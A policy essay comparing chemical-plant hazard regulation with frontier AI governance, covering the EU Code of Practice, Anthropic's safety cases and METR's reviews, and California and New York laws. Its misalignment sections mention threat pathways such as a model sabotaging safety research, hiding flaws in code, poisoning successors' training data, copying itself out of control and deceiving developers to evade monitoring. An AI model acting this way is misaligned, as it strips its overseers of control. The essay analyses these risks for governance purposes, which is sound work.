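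The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

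The Code tells signatories to look for hazards by considering examples including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. This initial search would cover both the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the Grok images. The Code also lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's surroundings, such as its tools, the number of users and its interactions with other models.

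A developer could use these sources to make a chart like the interaction matrix chemists use. Pairing each capability with each feature of the surroundings would give 14 × 13 = 182 combinations. Many would be harmless or meaningless, but a small team could review them all. The Code does not require signatories to search this way.

However, the next step may exclude many of the risks found in the search. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Grok images spread widely, but "nudifier" apps had existed for years, so xAI could argue that the risk was not specific to advanced models. A regulator could reply that the Code names such images as an example. Both arguments have support in the text, but the definition of a systemic risk comes from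 the AI Act itself and probably carries more weight.

The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but this requirement is in the rules for analysing risks that a signatory has already identified. A tester exploring cyber risks might find a different danger, which the signatory would then have to consider. However, the Code does not clearly require signatories to explore a model before deciding which risks to analyse. They can base their initial search for risks on published research, incident reports and information about similar models.

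Once a signatory has identified a risk, it must usually define measurable levels for it. If levels are unsuitable, it can use other criteria, except for the four named risks. It can therefore treat a newly found risk more flexibly than a named one, which makes sense because people may not yet know how to measure the new risk.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets no levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have defined some in documents that it sends only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. If it hasn't, its approach is hard to reconcile with the Code's wording of this rule.

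### What signatories have found

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. There is little public evidence that the duty to search for additional risks has led them to name any. The frameworks that OpenAI and xAI published in 2026 list only the Code's four named risks.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* compared developers' frameworks with the Code. It found that Anthropic's framework did not specify how the company would look for new kinds of risk before releasing a model, though its adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws could help. Google DeepMind promised to keep checking for other areas of severe risk. xAI had no specific process for unknown risks. Of the companies examined, Meta described the clearest process, which included workshops and new tests.

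Unlike the others, Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. In version 2 of its framework, Meta still promises to review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own compliance has been "materially undermined". The Code contains almost the same promise, so a company can evidently adopt parts of the Code without signing it. Companies that do sign may still not describe a thorough search in public.

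The lack of a fifth risk has several possible explanations. The signatories may have searched properly and found nothing that met the strict definition of a systemic risk. They may have found something and reported it only to the AI Office, since the Code only requires them to publish a summary and lets them remove sensitive information from it. Or they may not have looked beyond the four named risks. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but the AI Office can ask for the records of each company's search.

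The Code's provisions on repeating the analysis are stronger. Signatories must do brief checks throughout a model's life, and can schedule these for events such as the model gaining more users or new tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must repeat the whole process before major decisions such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

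### Who does the analysis

A performance-based trigger depends heavily on the people who apply it. The team at Morton dismissed the question of what a runaway reaction would do, and most of the reactive accidents with known causes involved poor hazard identification or evaluation. If coverage had depended on these companies' own analyses, many would probably have concluded that the rule did not apply.

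Carlucci and colleagues expect that analysts working from the same documents would draw different maps of the system and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make people's judgements open to inspection. These differences are acceptable when the aim is to find things to fix, but they are a bigger problem when the analysis decides whether the law applies, because two similar companies could end up with different duties.

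Having more than one team analyse a system reduces the chance of missing a hazard. If each team misses a particular hazard 30 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The benefit would be smaller in practice because experts with the same training tend to look for the same familiar hazards. SaferAI found that most AI companies committed to almost nothing that would help them discover unknown risks, and adding a second team that uses the same fixed categories would not change that.

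AI can reduce the work needed for a thorough analysis. Mylius points out that STPA breaks the analysis into small, clearly defined steps that a language model could do and a person could check. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest ways in which safeguards might fail, and warned that these suggestions can influence which possibilities people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out this kind of analysis. It identified hazards such as someone tampering with the system description, or a tool sending out a report with unresolved errors.

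Regulators need their own experts to judge whether a company's analysis is sound. When the Commission published the Code, the people who had led drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had too few staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and said it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier and consider what they meant for the office's work. A regulator in that position will struggle to notice hazards missing from a company's analysis.

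The company that does the analysis also has an interest in finding no hazard. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide how risky a model is before safeguards are applied, and either of them can approve its deployment. They may be honest, but a finding of high risk delays the company and costs it money. In New Jersey, an independent engineer or laboratory must verify a company's claim that a runaway reaction is impossible. An equivalent rule for AI would require an outside expert to check a developer's reasoning before the developer could conclude that a serious hazard was absent.

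An outside expert would need access to more than the finished report. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures, such as how much of their agents' activity they monitor, and give full operational data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then check whether a documented safeguard still worked, without the developer having to reveal its weak points to attackers.

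### Evidence from pollution planning

Some of the best evidence that compulsory analysis can change companies' behaviour comes from US pollution laws. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several states, including Massachusetts in 1989, passed laws requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The factories generally had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out.

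Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared manufacturing plants in 14 states that had these laws with plants in other states. The plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by about 30 percent more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law. This effect from planning alone is encouraging, but its fading suggests that companies made the easy improvements first or that later plans became a formality.

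The study has limits. States that pass environmental laws may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution, and researchers can only partly correct for this. The plants also reported their own emissions. But the study compared many plants over several years, so its evidence is much better than the evidence on whether the PSM Standard or New Jersey's reactive rule prevented accidents.

The results are harder to apply to catastrophic risks. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so a company can benefit from writing an honest plan. It can also check whether the plan worked by measuring its emissions every year. An AI developer that identifies a new catastrophic risk mostly takes on extra costs, and may never learn whether its safeguards prevented anything.

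These laws also mostly used lists to determine which facilities had to plan, typically those that handled more than a certain quantity of a listed toxic chemical. Bennear's study therefore supports requiring companies to analyse their own operations, but it doesn't show that regulators can rely on such an analysis to decide which companies a rule should cover.

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue for this kind of duty in AI. They point out that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for a regulator to specify one safe path for all of them, so they prefer rules that make each company identify and manage its own risks. They compare these rules to a leash, because the company can explore while the regulator keeps hold, and add that a leash works only if a person grips it firmly.

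The argument for flexible duties is strong, but it is not evidence that AI companies will search honestly for hazards they would rather not find. The EU Code could eventually provide such evidence if the AI Office recorded which risks each signatory identified before releasing a model and compared those records with later incidents.

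## Requiring developers to argue that a system is safe

A company that analyses its own hazards may prefer not to find any. The third alternative in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to the plant's operator. The operator must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator then examines the safety case.

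Requiring a safety argument matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a process is. T2 Laboratories had no data on what its mixture would do above 199°C. An inspector could have acted under OSHA's general duty clause only by showing that a recognised hazard existed. Under a safety case regime, T2 would have had to show that its reactor could survive a cooling failure, and the missing data would have counted against the company.

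### The Seveso directives and British law

Europe's rules of this kind began after an accident near Seveso, in northern Italy. On 10 July 1976, a runaway reaction at a chemical plant there released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982. The third and current directive, adopted in 2012, divides sites into two tiers by the quantities of dangerous substances they hold.

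Operators in the lower tier must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also submit a safety report in which they demonstrate that they have identified the major accidents that could happen and taken the necessary measures against them. They must review the report at least every five years. If the preventive measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the operator from using the plant.

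Britain applies these rules through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which it kept after leaving the European Union. It is stricter offshore, where an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. An offshore operator cannot run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has accepted its safety case.

A law that requires safety cases still has to define which facilities need one. Offshore, this depends on the type of facility, and nobody has to name the hazards in advance. On land, it depends on threshold quantities for 48 named substances and about 20 classes of hazard, such as substances that give off toxic gas on contact with water. Companies already have to classify their chemicals under European labelling law, so the directive can cover a new substance without anyone adding its name to the list. OSHA's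 list of reactive chemicals has no equivalent way to cover new substances.

### Substances that form when a process goes wrong

The directive also covers some substances that are not normally on the site. When operators work out which tier they are in, they must count dangerous substances that they could reasonably foresee forming "during loss of control of the processes", including in storage.

This clause would cover dioxin at a plant like the one near Seveso, which produced it unintentionally. The threshold for dioxins is one kilogram. The clause could also cover an accident like the one at Whitehall Leather, where two unlisted chemicals formed hydrogen sulfide.

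But the directive's quantity thresholds seriously limit what it covers. A site comes under the directive for hydrogen sulfide only at five tonnes, though far less can kill a truck driver. The threshold for sulfur dioxide, one of the gases Napp's batch gave off, is 50 tonnes, and the whole batch weighed about 3.7 tonnes. Sulfur dioxide from the blender therefore could not have brought Napp under the directive, although the rest of the site might have.

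The clause also applies only if a reaction could form enough of a listed or classified substance, however much heat or pressure it produces. The main danger at Morton was that the kettle would burst, and that alone would not trigger the clause. This part of the trigger is also performance-based, so a careless operator may not foresee that such a substance could form.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

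In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister the government had asked to investigate, concluded that fuel had most likely escaped during refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. Engineers had created the danger in stages. The duct was part of the original design. In the late 1970s they added a cooling unit that drew hot air through it for long periods in flight, and in the 1980s they added equipment for refuelling in the air. Like Napp's aluminium powder and water, the duct and the fuel were most dangerous together.

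The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of the safety case. It listed the aircraft's hazards zone by zone, including the one involving the duct. When it handed over the work in 2004, more than 40 percent of the hazards were still "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified", but BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The ministry's project team then wrongly classed the fire hazard from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

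Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The hazard was on the list, so a longer list would have made no difference. The people who wrote the safety case failed to evaluate the hazard, and nobody with the power to reject their argument did. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of failure because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

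Haddon-Cave still thought such documents were worth writing. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and easy to understand, and having the people who operate the system write them as far as possible.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic has moved its safety framework towards this approach in two main steps. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance to decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold, partly because such tests could miss new risks. Instead, it required its staff to make an affirmative case that the model was still far enough below the threshold. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework, which now describes what a developer should be able to argue for each threshold instead of specifying safeguards for future models.

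Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It sets four thresholds and recommends that any developer whose model reaches one make "a strong argument" for safety.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends that every developer be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep or improve its current filters, user vetting and security | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
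| New types of chemical or biological weapon: the model can replace scarce experts | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same for well-funded groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the model and give it sensitive access | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
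| Automated research in key fields: AI replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test alignment | Neither state-backed users, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a model. The same model might fall below the threshold when used as a homework tutor and above it when used to write the code for training its successor. This is closer to regulating a chemical process than a chemical, and few other frameworks have a similar threshold.

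Anthropic defines the threshold for automated research more precisely, at least for AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

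Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyber attacks, nuclear or radiological weapons, or manipulation. A person who used Claude to attack a power grid would not cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds, however capable the model was, although sabotage by a model could involve hacking. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher bar than OpenAI's. It handles other harms through its usage rules and separate legal documents.

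In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it "odd, even now" to leave out cyber risks. He understood the argument that a cyber attack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with the risk in practice. He has a point, since OpenAI paused work on Astra because of a cyber threshold it had written in advance. Anthropic is free to pause for the same reason, but its thresholds would not require it to consider doing so.

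### Commitments and recommendations

The right-hand column of the table describes the standards that Anthropic thinks would keep the world safe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them itself. Under earlier versions of the policy, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separates what it expects to achieve alone from what it would like the whole industry to do. It describes even the goals in its own safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as "hard commitments".

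It does make some firm procedural promises. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, give at least 200 employees the full text, and let staff report violations anonymously. It will also delay development in two situations if it has a model that reaches the threshold for automated research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
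- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match their overall reduction of risk.

Neither commitment applies if the race is close and even one competitor is careless. People who study these races worry most about this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

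Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as its strict biological filters.

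Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible, but it removes the main advantage of a safety case. A chemical company in Europe can't keep an unsafe plant open by pointing out that a rival's plant is worse, because the same authority regulates both. Anthropic has no such authority above it. It acknowledges this and writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are good enough.

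### Looking beyond the list

A Risk Report must cover the four threats in the policy "at a minimum". It must also explain the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess, and discuss anything else that is material to the analysis. Anthropic can therefore examine other hazards, but the policy does not clearly require it to look for them. A report that explained its criteria and covered only the four threats would comply.

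Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 has one section for each of four categories of risk and focuses on what the company considers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August 2026 report covers the same risks: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

In the section on misalignment, however, Anthropic had to address whether its analysis was complete. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company had identified eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model that weakens safety research, hides flaws in code, corrupts the training data of later models or copies itself out of the company's control. Anthropic needed this claim because ruling out those eight pathways shows little if it missed another important one.

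Requiring an argument has an advantage over a plain list, because it gives critics something to dispute. OSHA never had to argue that its 137 entries were enough, whereas Anthropic made a claim that Mowshowitz could dispute directly. He thought the eight pathways were useful examples, but that a company could not assume that ruling them out ruled out everything else, especially when it had designed its defences with those pathways in mind.

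He also objected that Anthropic's misalignment section excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code and concentrated on intentional harm, although much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents had been incidental. In February, Anthropic had included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of catastrophe. A hazard can therefore drop out of a safety argument when a developer redefines a term, even if the list of threats stays the same.

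### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible" in February and raised it to "low" in August. The August argument divides the risk into misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each one, it considers three factors:

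risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of broad hidden misalignment and safeguards would stop 80 percent of the harm. The risk is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent of the total harm. But misalignment that had escaped every test might well escape monitoring too. If safeguards then stopped only 10 percent of the harm, the risk would be 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent, four and a half times as high. Mowshowitz made this objection without using numbers. Anthropic partly allowed for it by claiming only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to work in such a case.

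Much of the argument also depends on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly. They struggle, for example, to reason without leaving traces in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

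That is a reasonable basis for judging the models of July 2026, but it will weaken as models improve. Anthropic expects this, and writes in its policy that an early safety argument may rely heavily on what models cannot do, while later ones will need evidence about monitoring, access and the models' tendencies. METR's reviewers found this later kind of evidence lacking. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

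Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ approved work that it had not properly examined. METR, by contrast, read the argument closely and published its objections, but it had little chance to check whether the safeguards worked as described.

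### The argument about automated research

METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February argument that its models could not automate research. By then the models did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer showed the models' limits. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

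METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent. Five employees first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted each of them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it.

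METR also found a gap in the logic. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could greatly accelerate progress without full automation. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the overall direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. In an earlier review of a sabotage report, METR (2026) also gave weight to several weeks of use without a major incident.

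A clean record is evidence about what a model can do, because millions of users would probably notice if it could replace research teams. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures. The Nimrod flew for years with both the hot duct and the refuelling equipment in place, and partly because of that record, people did not look closely.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was "less confident" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. The company was writing about Model 2, an internal model that it did not plan to release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more non-public information from Anthropic. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July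 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date to which the August report applies. It clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to a third of its usual pace and AI tripled it, the pace would look normal and the threshold would not be crossed.

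Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace gives less reason to expect. This is coherent, and there is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold. But Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold that its model has technically crossed if the result seems harmless. A developer can argue more easily that its system is safe if it can also change what it has to show.

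### Whether the safeguards match the argument

The Nimrod's safety case did not describe the aircraft accurately, and Anthropic has had a similar problem. In a February report, it named real-time filters among its main protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed in August that these filters had not been running on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, which probably reduced the danger. Still, for at least part of that time, readers of the February report would have thought the protection was more complete than it was.

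However, the public learned of the lapse because Anthropic reported it. The policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. A developer that published only a list of tracked categories would have had no such duty. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of these reports, credits them with revealing a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But the August report, at 186 pages, is much longer than the short document Haddon-Cave recommended.

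### Who can reject the argument

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that safety cases could be useful both for companies that regulate themselves and for governments. It also said that a lot of work remained before such arguments could substantively inform decisions.

Two years later, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supported outside evaluation but still warned that plans to audit developers were getting ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, whereas an engineer reviewing a chemical plant's safety report can repeat the calorimetry.

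Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can also request a review. METR's reviews show that Anthropic sometimes invites criticism when it does not have to. But the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision depends largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they lack the power of European regulators, who can close a chemical plant if they find its protections seriously deficient.

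## Laws that define hazards by outcome

US law never required a safety case from Napp, Morton or T2 Laboratories, but it did impose a broad duty on all three that did not depend on a list of chemicals. The General Duty Clause, part of the 1970 law that created OSHA, requires employers to keep their workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure workers. The clause defines a hazard mainly by its outcome, so an employer can violate it with a mixture of two unlisted chemicals as well as a tank of chlorine.

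California's and New York's AI laws also define the risks they cover by outcome, and several federal proposals would let the government act against dangerous models in general.

### The General Duty Clause

OSHA can use the general duty clause when it has no specific standard for a hazard. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, OSHA must then prove that the hazard exists, that the employer or its industry recognises it, that it is likely to cause death or serious injury, and that a feasible remedy exists.

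Suppose an inspector had visited Whitehall Leather before the night in 1999 when a driver unloaded sodium hydrosulfide into the wrong tank. The inspector could have shown fairly easily that such a mix-up would produce a deadly gas and that checking the delivery papers would make one less likely. It would have been harder to prove that the hazard was recognized, because OSHA would have had to show that the tannery or its industry knew about the reaction, not just that chemists did.

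OSHA can prove that a hazard was recognized by citing a consensus standard, in which a body such as the NFPA or the American Petroleum Institute sets out good practice. The standard can also help show that a remedy is feasible. In 2001 OSHA told the board that it knew of no such standard for managing reactive hazards, so it lacked useful evidence for two of the four points. It could still have used a company's own records. At Morton, for example, the 1989 fax recommending emergency equipment would have been good evidence if an inspector had found it.

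The recognition test also excludes hazards that nobody knows about, so the clause works best for hazards that are already documented, even though it has no list. T2's owners apparently did not know about the second reaction in their mixture, and the literature did not warn of it. To use the clause, OSHA would have had to argue that the industry recognised the more general danger of losing cooling.

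EPA's general duty clause, which Congress passed in 1990, is broader in some respects. It requires companies to look for hazards using suitable assessment methods, and it also covers hazards that industry standards don't address. EPA can also issue an order before an accident if it finds a possible "imminent and substantial endangerment".

### OSHA's record with the clause

After the board recommended a wider PSM Standard, OSHA's head, John Henshaw, said the agency would instead give guidance to industry and rely on the General Duty Clause. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* looked into how often OSHA had used the clause against reactive hazards. Mike Marshall, who coordinated enforcement of the PSM Standard, said OSHA had no database of inspections for those hazards.

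A search of General Duty Clause inspections for the words "chemical" and "reaction" found 55 since 1986, or roughly three a year. Marshall warned that some of these might not involve reactive hazards and that the search could have missed others. A different keyword search returned 194 results. Marshall also said that OSHA preferred to use the PSM Standard where possible because the standard was easier to enforce. The clause, he said, had the advantage that it could apply to any situation.

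These figures do not show how many inspections took place before an accident. OSHA does not have to wait for one, but an accident provides much of the evidence it needs, since a hazard is hard to deny after an explosion. Without a list of covered plants, an inspector also has no simple way to decide which tannery or mixing shop to visit. For reactive hazards, OSHA has probably used the clause mostly to penalise employers after accidents.

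### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses training compute and revenue to determine which developers must publish a safety framework. It then uses an outcome to determine which hazards the framework must address. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

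- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's law covers a hazard only if the harm is large enough and comes about in a way the legislature named in advance. A purely performance-based definition would require only that the harm be large enough, so California's definition is partly list-based.

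The second test leaves out some obvious dangers. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack that shuts down a power grid and kills 60 people, SB 53 does not appear to count this as a catastrophic risk, because the attack involves none of the listed weapons, a human supervises it, and the model does what its user wants. Yet the law's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern. An unsupervised agent that stole $1.2 billion through fraud would count, because the law includes theft by false pretences.

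The law also excludes some harms. A fall in the value of a company's shares, however large, does not count as property damage. Lawful activity by the federal government is exempt. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is also exempt, unless the model contributed materially to the harm.

California may be slow to notice if the three routes to disaster in its definition of catastrophic risk become outdated. Each year, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature can change that definition at any time, as OSHA could have changed its chemical list, but no official is required to check whether the definition still makes sense.

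### Three events under the California text

The following examples are invented, and the table applies each part of the definition to them.

| Event | Enough harm? | A single incident? | A listed route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes and releases a pathogen with a model's help, and 200 people die | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the help was expert-level |
| An unattended agent disables a hospital network, and 12 patients die | Only with at least 39 serious injuries as well, or more than $1 billion in damage | Probably | Yes, if it was a cyberattack |
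| A chatbot worsens the mental health of thousands of users over a year | Possibly | No | No |

In the first case, the developer might argue that the model had only repeated public information. SB 53 excludes information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion would cover a recipe copied from a journal, but probably not advice on why one person's experiment had failed, because no journal would contain that advice.

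The word "weapon" also excludes accidents from the first route. If a legitimate laboratory followed a model's bad advice and accidentally released the same pathogen, the event would not qualify, even if the same number of people died.

The hospital case depends partly on what counts as a cyberattack, a term SB 53 does not define. If an agent broke into the network to steal data, that would probably qualify. Shutting the network down by mistake while installing an update might not, although patients would be in just as much danger.

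The 12 deaths alone would not make this a catastrophe under SB 53, but the developer might still have to report them. The law has a separate category, the critical safety incident, which includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so a single injured patient could be enough. The developer would have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

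The third case falls outside the definition for two reasons. The harm builds up over thousands of conversations, and a chatbot that flatters or upsets people does not use any of the three listed routes. Removing the words "single incident" alone would not cover it. A court also might not treat psychological harm as a serious injury. OpenAI's compliance framework uses almost the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law but adds harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice.

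### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) now closely resembles California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

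The amendments bring some of New York's main definitions into line with California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states require the harm to arise from a single incident. Harm spread over many users would therefore pose the same problem in New York as in California. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

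Unlike California, New York gives a regulator broad power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office for this purpose within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could perhaps clarify terms that developers interpret differently, without waiting for the legislature. But an agency usually cannot rewrite a definition in a statute, so adding a new route to disaster to the definition would probably require a new law.

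### The federal bills

Congress had not passed any of the three main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft of almost 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so developers might have had to consider harms that build up across many users. The draft's definition of critical safety incidents did not require anyone to have been hurt, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which California law includes.

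Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

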